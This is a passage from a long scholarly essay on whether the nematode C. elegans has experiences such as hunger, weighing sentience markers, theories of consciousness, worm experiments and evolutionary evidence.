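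Irvine assessed worms against 14 criteria that the biologist Lynne Sneddon and colleagues proposed in 2014, mainly for fish and invertebrates. Besides the responses in the table, worms show bodily stress responses to heat and toxic metals. Irvine concluded that only one of the 14 criteria, learning to avoid a particular place, is valid as it stands. She considered five more, including trade-offs and long-term avoidance, valid only if the animal also shows the kind of flexible learning and decision-making that goes with consciousness in general. She rejected most of the rest or found them unclear.

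Goldfish meet Irvine's higher standard. In one experiment they learned which part of a tank gave electric shocks, avoided it more when the shocks were stronger, and remembered this for at least 24 hours. A worm that has learned to avoid a smell needs no memory of places, because it can crawl towards where the smell is weaker. Irvine is also impressed by how hermit crabs judge shells, because they remember what they learn for up to 40 minutes. She still thinks pain may be widespread among animals.

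The obvious objection to Irvine's argument is that it assumes the answer. She takes it that worms feel nothing and concludes that a marker they pass is not a reliable sign of pain, but someone who trusts the marker could conclude from the same experiments that worms may well feel pain. Irvine admits that her assumption "may simply be question begging". It is a common assumption, though. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited by Andrews in *What is it like to be a crab?*, 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards consciousness in worms, compared with 35 per cent for flies and 65 per cent for fish.

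Parts of her case don't depend on the assumption. Rats can learn a simple form of avoidance using only the spinal cord, which few people think is conscious, and this weakens simple avoidance learning as a marker of sentience. The argument that painkillers should work on any animal with nociceptors doesn't need the assumption either.

The rest of Irvine's argument is more open to challenge. Irvine wrote in 2020 that worms, unlike goldfish, do not learn about places. The T-maze experiment came out a year later. If its worms were learning about places, the species may pass the kind of test that Irvine proposed as an improvement. She would then have to reject that marker as well, or take the possibility that worms feel more seriously. Someone who is certain that worms feel nothing will always reject the marker, and then no experiment on worms could count as evidence of feeling.

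Her standard is also stricter than the marker method requires. She wants behaviour that only pain can produce, but a sign that sometimes occurs without pain can still be evidence of pain, just as a fever is evidence of flu although other illnesses cause it. In a later commentary on the eight criteria, Irvine favoured using a few largely independent criteria, each designed to separate pain from nociception, so that meeting even one or two would be strong evidence. Using independent criteria would avoid counting the same fact twice.

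### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Andrews takes the third option. Andrews (2022), in *All Animals are Conscious*, argues that the marker method all but guarantees a positive answer for any animal that researchers choose to study, even a sponge, which has no neurons. She has three reasons:

- Finding a marker counts in favour of consciousness, but failing to find one does not count against it. The philosopher Michael Tye thinks that having only about 300 neurons undermines the case for the worm. Andrews replies that nobody knows how many neurons consciousness needs, or whether it needs any.
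- Researchers keep finding new markers by looking for features that go with the old ones. Oxytocin has a role in human bonding and learning, for example, and worms have a related chemical, nemotocin, which affects their learning and mating.
- When a marker turns up somewhere unexpected, researchers give it less weight but rarely drop it. Conversation is a classic sign of consciousness in people, and language models can now hold one. Andrews, who takes these models to be unconscious, concludes that conversation needs support from other markers.

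Evidence that any animal is conscious can therefore only accumulate, and the method can never separate conscious animals from non-conscious ones. Andrews thinks that doing so requires a well-supported theory of consciousness, which researchers will struggle to find while they study mainly humans and monkeys. She compares their approach to working out how machines add by taking apart an electronic calculator instead of an abacus. She proposes taking "all animals are conscious" as a working hypothesis and asking how each animal is conscious. *C. elegans* would then be an ideal animal to study.

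Birch's group disagrees with the first step. They think sentience is unlikely if good studies look for the other signs and find them absent. Their list does not guarantee a positive answer in practice either, because sea anemones score very low on it. A few studies report associative learning in anemones, but the group thought these justified medium confidence at most. Andrews's guarantee holds only if researchers can add new markers, which they can't do if they fix the list before they start.

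Branding argues in *Can a marker approach exclude?* that the dispute comes from how researchers choose their markers. If they start from features that make people seem conscious and look for similar features in animals, the method works like a metal detector that responds to gold but misses titanium. Finding a marker is evidence of consciousness, but finding none does not show that the animal lacks it. If they choose markers based on what consciousness does, a negative result can be evidence against consciousness. Birch has suggested that conscious perception helps with reversal learning and with transferring what an animal learns through one sense to another. An animal that cannot do such things probably lacks whatever makes them possible.

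This reply works only if consciousness does the same job in every animal. Branding compares consciousness to keratin, which forms scales and claws in reptiles but also hooves and fur in mammals. Someone who had studied only reptiles would get keratin's functions wrong. Similarly, to learn what consciousness does across animals, researchers would first need to know which animals have it.

Others find Andrews's starting point too generous. Bayne et al. (2024) describe it as "an assumption that few would want to make", and ask whether it extends to Placozoa, tiny flat sea animals with no neurons. Their first point describes what most people find plausible, and opinion about animals has changed before. A better objection is that comparing conscious animals with unconscious ones helps researchers discover what makes an animal conscious, and on her hypothesis there are no unconscious animals. Andrews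 could answer that researchers can still compare different states of the same animal, such as a worm awake and under anaesthetic.

Her strongest point is that scientists should study consciousness in simple animals, which they can do without assuming that all animals are conscious. They only have to stop assuming that worms are not. An experimenter who makes neither assumption can learn from the worm whether or not it is conscious. A theory built on Andrews's hypothesis could mistake ordinary sensing for experience if worms are unconscious, and Irvine's assumption leads researchers to throw out good markers if worms are conscious.

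### Revising the list

Defenders of markers take a less drastic view, that any list is provisional and difficult cases help to improve it. The eight criteria are a revision of seven that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. Birch and colleagues broadened one of the seven, having receptors for opioids, because other animals might use different chemicals to control pain. They replaced another, responding to harm much as a person would, because a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling the pain, so the withdrawal cannot be evidence of the feeling.

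The worm may be useful in the same way for the trade-off marker. Because the worm's mechanism for making trade-offs is simple, Brown and Birch narrowed the marker rather than dropping it.

Whether this is progress depends on the reason for each change. The hot-stove argument is a good reason, because it comes from what happens in people and would hold whichever animals passed or failed. Birch and colleagues' reasons for excluding sensitisation, in which an animal reacts more strongly after repeated stimulation, are more mixed. They point out that jellyfish and anemones show it without a central nervous system, and add that scientists will not widely accept a criterion that such animals can meet. That may be good advice on reaching agreement, but it also lets existing opinions about jellyfish influence the list, much as Andrews complains. Her complaint will apply again if researchers tighten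 the trade-off criterion only because worms pass it, but not if they tighten it because people can make the same trade-offs without any feeling.

The group has kept the basic design. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an updated assessment, again use eight criteria.

### Where the New York Declaration draws the line

On 19 April 2024 a group of biologists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo were its lead organisers. The signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. They see "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including "at minimum, cephalopod mollusks, decapod crustaceans and insects", according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*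 (2024).

Nematodes are not on the list, but the words "at minimum" leave room for them. This wording allowed Andrews and Birch to sign the same text even though they disagree about whether markers can ever rule an animal out. The signatories also hold that it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness when making decisions that affect an animal, so being on the list has practical consequences.

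The Declaration had grown from 40 signatories to 480 by November 2024, when the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau called it a "broad overstatement" in The Transmitter and warned that it could harm research. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, takes the Declaration as a sign that the idea of consciousness in many invertebrates has become less controversial among scientists. He is more cautious about nematodes, and in a 2024 book he made them one of four priorities for further investigation.

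## Testing the worm against theories of consciousness

Learning and trade-offs go together with experience in people, but a list of markers does not explain why. A theory of consciousness would explain it by identifying some process in the nervous system as the basis of experience, and biologists can then look for that process in the worm. The leading theories have different implications for the worm, sometimes because of experiments on worms and sometimes because of assumptions theorists made before looking at worms.

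### A model of the body in space

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron have the theory that bears most directly on hunger. *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016) starts from the work of the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who traced human experience to the midbrain and nearby structures beneath the cortex. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, but no part of it seems essential for having any experience at all. Damage to the midbrain disrupts this basic capacity more easily. Renewed activity beneath the cortex also predicts when people will emerge from anaesthesia or coma.

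Merker explains this by what the midbrain does. An image can shift across an animal's eye because something has moved or because the animal has. The midbrain combines several senses with information about the body's own movement to work out where the animal is in relation to the things around it. Neighbouring structures add the body's needs, producing a single model of the animal in its surroundings, in which food matters more when the animal is hungry. Klein and Barron argue that insects build the same kind of model with different brain structures. The central complex keeps track of where the insect is heading, the mushroom bodies store what it has learned, and small clusters of neurons signal states such as hunger.

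Klein and Barron think the worm has no such model. They accept that it has a centralised nervous system, combines its senses and learns. But they say it cannot detect where objects lie around it, so it can connect two things only when they occur together. Hungry rats, ants and bees go back to places where they have found food before, even if none is there now, but according to Klein and Barron, hungry worms just move more and disperse at random.

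Parts of that description are too strong. A worm searches differently depending on how long ago it left food and how dense that food was. It also has some spatial information, though this doesn't amount to a map. According to *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a single interneuron combines posture, movement and sensation to detect how a stimulus is distributed in space. *Dopamine signaling tunes spatial pattern selectivity in C. elegans* describes experiments on whether worms can tell patterns in their surroundings apart by touch. Becerra and colleagues report that worms prefer some patterns to others, and that starvation and past experience change the preference.

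### What the worm remembers in a maze

The T-maze experiment, published five years after Klein and Barron's paper, is a more serious challenge. In *Caenorhabditis elegans learning in a structured maze is a multisensory behavior* (2021), Gourgou, Adiga and colleagues put each worm once into a maze with food in one arm. They moved the worms that reached the food to a clean maze with no food or smell. More than 70 per cent entered the arm on the same side as before. Worms that had found no food in the first maze split evenly between the two arms. The memory lasted less than five minutes.

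A worm could do this without any idea of where it is. *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?* (Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero, 2022) reports that trained worms curve slightly towards the rewarded side throughout the test, and do not seem to recognise the junction and then choose. The curve tends to bring them to the wall on that side, which they follow into the correct arm. Sakelaris and colleagues built a simplified model from the worm's wiring map and reproduced the bias by strengthening a single connection between the circuits that bend the body towards the back and the belly.

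One problem for the model is that about half the worms flipped over between training and test but still reached the correct arm. A worm on agar lies on its side, so bending towards its belly takes it left or right depending on which side it is lying on. The bias should therefore have sent the flipped worms into the wrong arm. Perhaps a worm can detect which side it is lying on and correct for it, which would be a more sophisticated use of body position than anyone had expected. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* adds that 75 per cent of the successful worms also repeated their earlier choice between crawling along the floor and along the wall, which a bias to left or right does not obviously explain.

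The experiment therefore shows that a worm's past can guide its movement when no food is present, which Klein and Barron thought impossible. It does not show that the worm represents the food, because a turning bias can guide an animal without representing anything. To match the behavior of Klein and Barron's hungry ants, a worm would have to set off for the remembered arm more readily when hungry than when fed. Ideally, it would also reach that arm from a new starting point, where the old bias would send it the wrong way.

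### A copy of the worm's own commands

When people move their eyes, the room does not seem to jump. The brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles, called a corollary discharge or efference copy, and uses it to discount the change that the movement causes. Becerra and colleagues credit the worm with this mechanism and call it a rudimentary self-model. They cite Ji, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2021), *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, but that group found that the signal helps sustain a motor state, which is a different function.

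Ji and colleagues studied worms crawling towards warmth. A worm weaves as it crawls, so the temperature under it keeps rising and falling. The sensory neuron AFD followed these changes. AIY, a neuron connected to AFD, responded to temperature while the worm moved forwards but hardly at all while it backed up. AIY also became active when the worm moved forwards at a constant temperature. The same pattern appeared in immobilised worms, so AIY was receiving a copy of the movement command rather than sensory feedback from moving.

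Killing the RIM interneurons removed the copy. AIY then tracked temperature whichever way the worm was moving, and the worm more often abandoned a forward run after a period of cooling. The copy therefore sustains the worm's current movement. In the group's simulations, a copy that reinforced the ongoing movement helped the worm up the gradient, while one that opposed it worked worse than no copy.

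The copy makes the worm less easily distracted by temperature changes that its own weaving causes. Similarly, a central-heating thermostat with a delay doesn't respond to brief draughts, though it has no model of the house.

### The fruit fly larva

Klein and Barron believe that insects have experiences, but fruit fly larvae make this hard to reconcile with their argument that worms don't. Becerra and colleagues point out that a larva explores a new place much as a worm does, in runs broken by turns in new directions. If this kind of search shows that worms feel nothing, larvae presumably feel nothing either, and flies start having experiences only later in development. Klein and Barron could accept that, or they could reply that the larva's brain can do more than its search reveals. But then the worm's search is poor evidence too, and their argument has to rest on what the worm's brain does.

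A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, allow for her own hunger and the colony's needs, avoid predators, and keep enough energy to fly home. In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) propose that her brain translates all this information into a common format and uses it to estimate the value of each possible action. Each estimate has several parts, such as food gained and energy spent, which the brain cannot simply add up with fixed weights. Klein and Barron call the system that does the translating a phenomenal interface because it represents the world from the animal's own position and in terms of its own needs.

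They exclude the worm because its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another, with no common format. Research on hunger partly supports this view, since different peptides adjust different neurons. Lei and colleagues' experiments fit it less well, because infection changed the worms' behaviour only when they faced the barrier and the food smell together. A weighted sum of separate drives would not easily produce that pattern. Still, responding to that combination is far simpler than planning a foraging trip.

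Klein and Barron's case against the worm also has a logical gap. If Merker is right, the midbrain is enough for experience in people. As Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), Klein and Barron argue by analogy that a system doing the same job is enough in insects. To exclude the worm, they also need to claim that no animal can have experience without such a system, and evidence that something is sufficient does not show that it is necessary. They acknowledge that they start by assuming which structures suffice, and they leave open how abstractly to describe the interface, which has to cover both blind people and bees. We can be fairly confident that a worm has nothing like a bee's model of its surroundings, but much less confident that it therefore feels nothing.

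### Unlimited associative learning

In 2007 Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed that an animal has a very basic form of consciousness if integrated sensations guide its actions and let it learn flexibly by association. Zalucki and colleagues think the worm meets that definition. Ginsburg and Jablonka have since adopted a more demanding test, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that passes can go on learning about itself and the world in an open-ended way. They argue that this takes nearly everything that theorists associate with consciousness, including combined senses, memory and flexible values. The test requires three abilities:

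- **Compound learning:** the animal learns about a combination as distinct from its parts. A worm might learn that a smell and a taste together mean food, though neither does alone.
- **Second-order conditioning:** something the animal has already learned teaches it about something new. After learning that a smell means food, a worm might come to like a texture that it had met only with the smell.
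- **Trace conditioning:** the animal links two events although the first has ended before the second begins.

Nobody has shown compound learning in the worm. Becerra and colleagues credit it with second-order learning, in which an animal learns about a new signal because it is paired with one the animal has already learned. But they cite experiments on blocking and context conditioning, which are different abilities. In blocking, an animal that already knows a smell predicts food learns little about a taste that the experimenter adds to the smell, presumably because the food is no longer a surprise. In context conditioning, what the animal has learned depends on its surroundings.

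The worm's values do change in simpler ways. Salt normally attracts worms, but after they spend 15 minutes or more with salt and no food, it strongly repels them. This lasts less than five minutes. Ginsburg and Jablonka look for changes that are more arbitrary and last longer.

Trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the two events to be linked, has attracted the most interest because people seem to need awareness to learn this way. An experimenter might sound a tone and then blow a puff of air at someone's eye. If the two overlap, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they notice the connection. If a gap separates them, people seem to learn only if they notice the connection, according to *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*. One explanation is that a brain cannot have circuits ready for every possible pair of events and delay, so it has to hold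 on to the tone and work out that the tone matters. Dylla, Galili and colleagues (2013), in *Trace conditioning in insects*, make the more modest point that the brain must keep some neural trace of the first event after it ends.

Bhatla and Horvitz, in *Investigating C. elegans Learning as a Possible Approach*, suggested studying consciousness through learning in worms because worms are so easy to manipulate. The usual evidence that worms fail at trace conditioning comes from Bhatla's 2014 MIT doctoral thesis, *Tasting light through hydrogen peroxide*. But the evidence is mixed. In preliminary reports, worms learned to back away from a neutral smell paired with harmful light, even when a gap separated the two. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* reports that when experimenters paired a smell with acid, learning became weaker as the gap grew longer. The experimenters soaked the worms in these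 chemicals, though, so traces of one may have lingered until the other arrived.

Whether researchers find trace conditioning can depend heavily on their method. They had not shown it in fruit fly larvae until they built a tracker that could activate a larva's smell neurons with light and its harm-sensing pathway with heat, at precise times. *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae* reports that larvae trained with this equipment learned across a gap of more than five seconds. Experimenters could try the same with worms by using light to activate a neuron for a neutral smell and then, after a delay, the harm-sensing neuron ASH. Because light can start and stop a neuron's activity abruptly, no chemical would linger during the delay.

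Even a firm failure would not show that worms lack experience. Ginsburg, Jablonka and Birch present unlimited associative learning as a positive marker, meaning that its presence is evidence of experience but its absence leaves the question open. Evidence from vertebrates suggests they are right. Trace conditioning usually requires the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A person with a badly damaged hippocampus may be unable to connect a tone with a later puff of air, but still feels hungry. Success would not settle the matter either, because a slowly fading signal in one sensory neuron could bridge a short gap between two events. The case would be stronger if worms could bridge gaps of different lengths between many different events.

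Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka also predict that animals without unlimited associative learning pass the effects of stress on to their offspring more widely than animals with it. Worms do inherit an avoidance of harmful bacteria from their parents, but Becerra and colleagues consider the prediction unproven because research on this kind of inheritance in vertebrates has only recently begun.

### Integrated information

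Supporters of integrated information theory hold that a system has experience to the extent that its parts together specify more about its past and future than they do separately. They call the extra amount phi (φ).

For example, suppose two on/off switches copy each other at every step. If you know the state of both now, you know both at the next step, which is 2 bits of information. If you know the state of only one, you know nothing about its own next state. The whole therefore carries 2 bits more than its parts taken separately. If each switch copied itself instead, each would carry 1 bit about its own future and the whole would carry 2, so the difference would be zero. The theory's official measure of phi is more complicated, but it compares the whole with its parts in a similar way.

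Phi depends on how a system is wired, so under this theory two systems that behave identically can differ in experience. A hungry worm crossing copper is therefore not evidence for or against the worm having experiences. The feedback loop between ASH and RIM is more relevant, because a system whose signals run in only one direction has a phi of zero, and feedback can raise it.

Nobody can calculate phi exactly for the worm. If each of its 302 neurons had just two states, the nervous system would have 2^302 possible states, or about 8 × 10^90. Becerra and colleagues print this as 8.148 × 10^9, which drops a zero from the exponent and makes the task look manageable. A computer that examined a billion billion states every second would need about 8 × 10^72 seconds just to examine each state once, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Finding phi also requires comparing many ways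 of dividing the system into parts, and the worm's real neurons can have many more than two states.

In 2016, Antonopoulos and colleagues simplified the network of connections among 277 neurons. They grouped the neurons into densely connected communities, reducing the network to six nodes. They then simulated its activity, using the same equations for a simple neuron at every node, and calculated a statistical stand-in for phi. The result was above zero, which Becerra and colleagues count as evidence of integration.

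The simulation's positive phi is very weak evidence that C. elegans is conscious, because almost any set of nodes that influence one another would give a positive value. Its six identical nodes leave out most of what makes hunger interesting, including peptides that act without synapses and the differences between neurons. The simulation also used no recordings from living worms. Anyone who already accepts integrated information theory hardly needs the simulation, because the worm's wiring map shows plenty of feedback loops. A positive phi also would not show whether the worm's experience included hunger.

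### Broadcasting across the brain

According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of a stimulus when information about it spreads across the brain, so that systems for memory, evaluation and movement can use it. Activity from a faint stimulus may stay in the sensory areas, but a stimulus slightly above the threshold sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity called ignition. Researchers have found signs of ignition in monkeys and crows.

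As far as Becerra and colleagues know, nobody has observed ignition in the worm. Some information does spread widely through its brain. In a 2015 study by Kato and colleagues, activity across much of the brain followed the worm's movement commands, and it continued when the researchers silenced an important premotor neuron. But these patterns reflect the worm's actions rather than what it senses. In the recordings by Ji and colleagues, temperature strongly affected AFD and AIY but had little effect on the premotor and motor neurons. Traces of the temperature signal appeared further along only after the researchers killed RIM. They tested only one sense in a handful of animals, so the recordings are only modest evidence against a workspace.

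Hunger is a better candidate for broadcasting, since gut peptides can reach neurons throughout the worm. But each peptide seems to have its own targets, and no one has found a threshold at which a weak hunger signal suddenly becomes available to the whole brain. Experimenters could look for such a threshold by recording from the whole brain while offering the worm food smells it can barely detect. If the theory applies to the worm, the same faint smell should sometimes set off a brain-wide response and sometimes activate only a few cells.

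Not everyone thinks such a result would matter. Recent versions of the theory place the human workspace in the cortex, and on a strict reading the worm fails because it has no cortex. On a less strict reading, the workspace is a way of sharing information that any nervous system might have, so the worm might have one too. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that if the theory fully explains human experience, there is "no fact of the matter" about whether other animals are conscious. In that case, learning everything about how information moves through a worm would not tell us whether it is conscious.

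### Neuron numbers, maps and the cortex

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt think experience appears in brains that have many neurons of many types signaling back and forth, senses that map the body or the outside world, and modulators that assign value. Such brains can also direct attention and hold recent events in memory. The worm meets some of these criteria. Its 302 neurons fall into 118 anatomical classes, many connections run in both directions, and serotonin and octopamine change how it responds to food. But it does poorly on sensory maps, and it has only a few neurons of each type.

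Feinberg and Mallatt do not say how many neurons are enough or how detailed a map must be, so it is hard to tell how far the worm falls short. Klein and Barron reply that numbers matter only if they limit how a brain is organised, since bees do with a few neurons what mammals do with large brain regions. Their reply supports the case for insects, but it also means that having 302 neurons does not by itself count against the worm.

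Mallatt and colleagues also compare the worm's search for bacteria with the circling movements of a growing plant shoot. Both are persistent and serve a goal, but in their view neither involves a representation of the goal. The T-maze results weaken this comparison. Mallatt supports most of Klein and Barron's case for insects, although he and a co-author doubted parts of Merker's theory in a commentary on that case. According to *Gut consciousness*, these theorists place the origin of experience around the Cambrian, despite their differences.

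Brian Key draws the line much higher, and has argued that fish do not feel pain because they have no cortex. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) give a more general argument in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*. A brain often uses an internal model to predict the results of its own actions, as when someone reaching for a cup anticipates how it will feel. Key and colleagues think that experience requires a brain to predict its own processing of sensations, through layers of such models, and that a nervous system without the right structure for this cannot have experiences.

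Nothing known about the worm meets this requirement. The copy of the movement command in AIY sustains a run, but it does not predict a sensation, let alone how the brain will process one. The worm's behaviour could hardly change this conclusion, because Key and colleagues' requirement concerns the structure behind behaviour. However, much of the evidence for cortical theories comes from what people report, and the cortex is heavily involved in reporting. Some animals may therefore be able to feel hunger without a region that people need to describe it. Merker's evidence also supports this possibility. Supporters of the cortical view can answer that reports are the only direct evidence of experience that anyone has. Klein and Barron concede that their project will have little appeal for anyone who starts from the cortical view.

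### Sleep and anaesthesia

People lose consciousness in deep sleep and under some anaesthetics, so researchers can ask whether a worm's brain changes in similar ways. Worms sleep for about two hours at the end of each larval stage, and also after stress. They become still, take up a typical posture and are harder to rouse. If something interrupts their larval sleep, they make up for it later. During sleep, about three-quarters of the neurons that are active in a waking worm fall silent. Starved worms at first move more and sleep less, and later move less and sleep more.

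Worms also stop responding under isoflurane, a gas that keeps patients unconscious during surgery. In their review, Becerra and colleagues listed the effect of anaesthesia on the worm's brain-wide activity as a question for future research. Other researchers have imaged worms under isoflurane and found that the normal coordination between neurons breaks down. Propofol, the drug with the best evidence of removing consciousness in people, has no apparent effect on worms. The worm may lack a suitable target for the drug, so we can learn little from this about whether worms have experiences.

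A worm therefore has distinct waking and sleeping states, but this doesn't show that it has experiences, since a laptop has such states too. We know that some of these states remove experience in humans because people report it after waking. Stillness alone is a poor guide to whether experience has stopped, since people under ketamine may be unable to respond while having vivid experiences. Sleep and anaesthesia can still help check a theory's measurements. In flies, a set of values related to phi collapses under isoflurane, and in people the integration of information falls in deep sleep and recovers during dreaming. If a measure stayed the same in a waking and an anaesthetised worm, it would be hard to defend as a measure of the worm's experience.

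Becerra and colleagues draw six hallmarks of consciousness from the theories. They say the worm has two of them, distinct brain-wide states and the ability to integrate information. They answer "perhaps" on flexible values and on having a self, and "not known" on selective attention and on intentionality, which means having states that are about something. The corrections above weaken the evidence on values and the self. Their answer on intentionality is too pessimistic because they leave out the T-maze experiment. The worm's memory of which way to turn may not be about food, but it guides the worm when the food is gone.

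### What worm experiments could change

Some of the verdicts could change with a single good experiment, while others would survive almost any result.

| Theory | Present verdict on the worm | What it rests on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Barron | No experience | Worm experiments, plus the assumption that a unified model is necessary | Hungry worms reach remembered food from a new starting point |
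| Unlimited associative learning | Not shown | Worm experiments | Worms pass all three learning tests |
| Integrated information | Some experience | The theory, given that the worm has feedback loops | Proof that the loops add nothing, which is very unlikely |
| Global workspace | Not shown, or no experience if a cortex is required | Worm experiments on the first reading, the theory on the second | Ignition in the worm, on the first reading only |
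| Feinberg and Mallatt | No experience | Worm anatomy, plus thresholds they leave vague | Detailed maps of the body or surroundings |
| Key and colleagues | No experience | The theory's required structure | Evidence that the worm predicts its own sensory processing |

If worms took new routes to remembered food when hungry and learned across long gaps in time, they would pass the first two tests in the table. Klein and Barron would then have to reconsider, and Ginsburg and Jablonka would have their positive marker. A supporter of integrated information theory would learn nothing new, and Key could still reply that the worm does all this without experience.

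## Using evolution as evidence, and the mistakes to avoid

Researchers who apply theories of consciousness to the worm mostly look for some structure or process that people have. Evolution provides another kind of evidence. Biologists call a trait homologous in two animals if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and what we know about such a trait in one animal is evidence about it in the other.

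Weir uses this reasoning to defend the rat grimace scale. The grimace is only a reflex, but rats and humans share two brain regions involved in human pain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the nucleus accumbens. A hot surface on a person's hand or a rat's paw produces similar activity in both regions. Since both species inherited these regions from a common ancestor, what people feel is good evidence of what rats feel.

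The worm is a much more distant relative, whose last common ancestor with humans lived well over 500 million years ago. The worm has neither region, but it did inherit nerve cells, synapses and many signalling chemicals from that ancestor. Biologists can trace these by comparing genes across hundreds of species. They can't trace experience in the same way, because humans are the only species in which anyone can confirm it. We can therefore learn a lot about the worm's parts from its ancestry, but much less about whether it feels hungry.

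### Ranking animals from low to high

Living worms are our cousins, and their lineage has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated. A common mistake is to picture animals on a ladder, with worms near the bottom and humans at the top, and treat the lower ones as early versions of the higher ones. An animal can be small and simple because its ancestors were, or because its ancestors lost features.

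Biologists have mistaken simple animals for early-branching ones before. According to *Why study sleep in flatworms?*, they long thought flatworms belonged to the earliest branch of bilaterally symmetrical animals, partly because flatworms have no circulatory system or anus. Many researchers studied flatworms to learn how brains and learning began. Molecular data later placed flatworms elsewhere in the evolutionary tree.

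It is also a mistake to think that nematodes have changed very little, because they have lost many genes and gained new ones. *Strong functional patterns in the evolution of eukaryotic genomes* estimates that the nematode lineage has lost 1,477 kinds of protein domain, the building blocks of proteins, since the ancestor of two-sided animals. The paper's figures imply that this ancestor had about 4,700 kinds, so nematodes lost 31 per cent of them. The arthropod lineage lost 864, or 18 per cent. The estimate used only three nematode genomes, but Guijarro-Clarke et al. (2020), in *Widespread patterns of gene loss in the evolution of the animal kingdom*, compared 102 animal genomes and also found that nematodes were among the groups with the largest losses.

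The Hox genes, which lay out an animal's body from head to tail, show both processes. The ancestor that worms share with flies and humans probably had at least seven of them in a row. Kirangwa, Laetsch and colleagues examined 80 nematode species in *Evolutionary plasticity in nematode Hox gene complements and genomic loci arrangement* (2024). *C. elegans* has six Hox genes, which come from only four of the ancestral groups and are scattered among unrelated genes. One of the six, *nob-1*, is a recent duplicate found only in *C. elegans* and some of its close relatives.

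Animals can lose a gene and keep the ability it supported. Nematodes lack the sodium channels that many animals use for fast electrical signals, but *Eukaryotic Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels* suggests that their muscles use a type of calcium channel instead.

It is less clear that nematodes simplified their nervous systems. The roundworm *Ascaris*, a gut parasite far larger than *C. elegans*, also has about 300 neurons, although the two lineages separated some 350 million years ago. That similarity made the nematode nervous system look fixed, but both species belong to the same part of the nematode family tree. For *Analysis of Nematode Ventral Nerve Cords Suggests Multiple Instances of Evolutionary Changes*, Han, Ficca and colleagues (2026) collected nematodes from ponds, soil and beaches, including some from groups that branched off early, and counted the neurons in the cord that runs along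 the belly. A predatory species with teeth, *Mononchus aquaticus*, had about 198 neurons in this cord, four times as many as *C. elegans*. It also had many sensory neurons along its sides, where *C. elegans* has none that take up the same dye. When the researchers cut these worms in half, the rear halves were still bending after 30 minutes, while those of *C. elegans* had almost stopped within ten.

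Han and colleagues had expected to find that nematodes simplified their nervous system once, but their neuron counts can only be explained by at least two changes. The first nematodes may have had many neurons, with two lineages later losing some, or few, with two lineages later gaining more. The group identified neurons by the appearance of their stained nuclei and did not count those in the head, where most of the hunger circuits lie.

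The worm's lineage certainly lost genes and may have lost neurons. If it did lose neurons, the worm could also have lost an experience of hunger that its ancestors had, much as cave fish lost their eyes. If it didn't, the worm might still resemble those ancestors in this respect. Either way, we can't treat the worm's hunger as a sample of what hunger was like when nervous systems were new.

### Treating a shared molecule as a shared feeling

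Many of the chemicals that signal hunger or fullness in the worm also do so in flies, mice and people. This doesn't show that the animals share these feelings, because the same chemical can signal different things in different animals.

Insulin-like peptides can accompany food shortage in one animal and plenty in another. When a worm goes without food, its gut releases insulin-like peptides that make it bolder. In fruit flies, *A novel satiety sensor detects circulating glucose and suppresses food consumption* reports that the cells that make insulin help to stop the fly eating when its blood sugar rises. The role of serotonin also varies. In the worm it is usually a sign of food, but in fruit fly larvae it also helps to produce an effect of hunger. The larvae avoid the smell of geranyl acetate when they are full, and *Mechanisms of Variability Underlying Odor-Guided Locomotion* describes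 serotonin neurons that make the smell more attractive when the larvae are hungry.

Octopamine in the worm resembles noradrenaline, which helps to keep mammals awake and alert, but neither system descends from the other. The two chemicals have similar structures, and both respond to feeding. In mice, noradrenaline neurons become active as a hungry animal approaches food, and *Natural locus coeruleus dynamics during feeding* reports that this response disappears once the mouse has eaten enough. Bauknecht and Jékely (2017), in *Ancient coexistence of norepinephrine, tyramine, and octopamine signaling in bilaterians*, found receptors for noradrenaline, octopamine and tyramine together in three marine animals, including an annelid worm and an acorn worm, which is more closely related to us. Most of the receptors responded best to the chemical that their family history predicted, so the common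 ancestor of these animals must have had all three systems. Most nematodes and insects later lost the noradrenaline receptors, and vertebrates lost the octopamine receptors. Bauknecht and Jékely warn that octopamine is therefore a poor model for noradrenaline. By the same reasoning, the worm's lack of noradrenaline is poor evidence that it is never alert.

Some hunger signals are much older than any brain. Jellyfish, which have nets of nerves but no central brain, separated from our lineage before two-sided animals appeared. The Scientist's *The Origins of Hunger Regulation* describes an experiment with GLWamide, a peptide that makes the jellyfish *Cladonema* eat less, and MIP, which regulates appetite in fruit flies. Jellyfish bathed in MIP ate fewer shrimps, and flies bred to make GLWamide instead of MIP stuck out their mouthparts for sugar water less often. The signal has changed so little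 that each animal still responds to the other's version.

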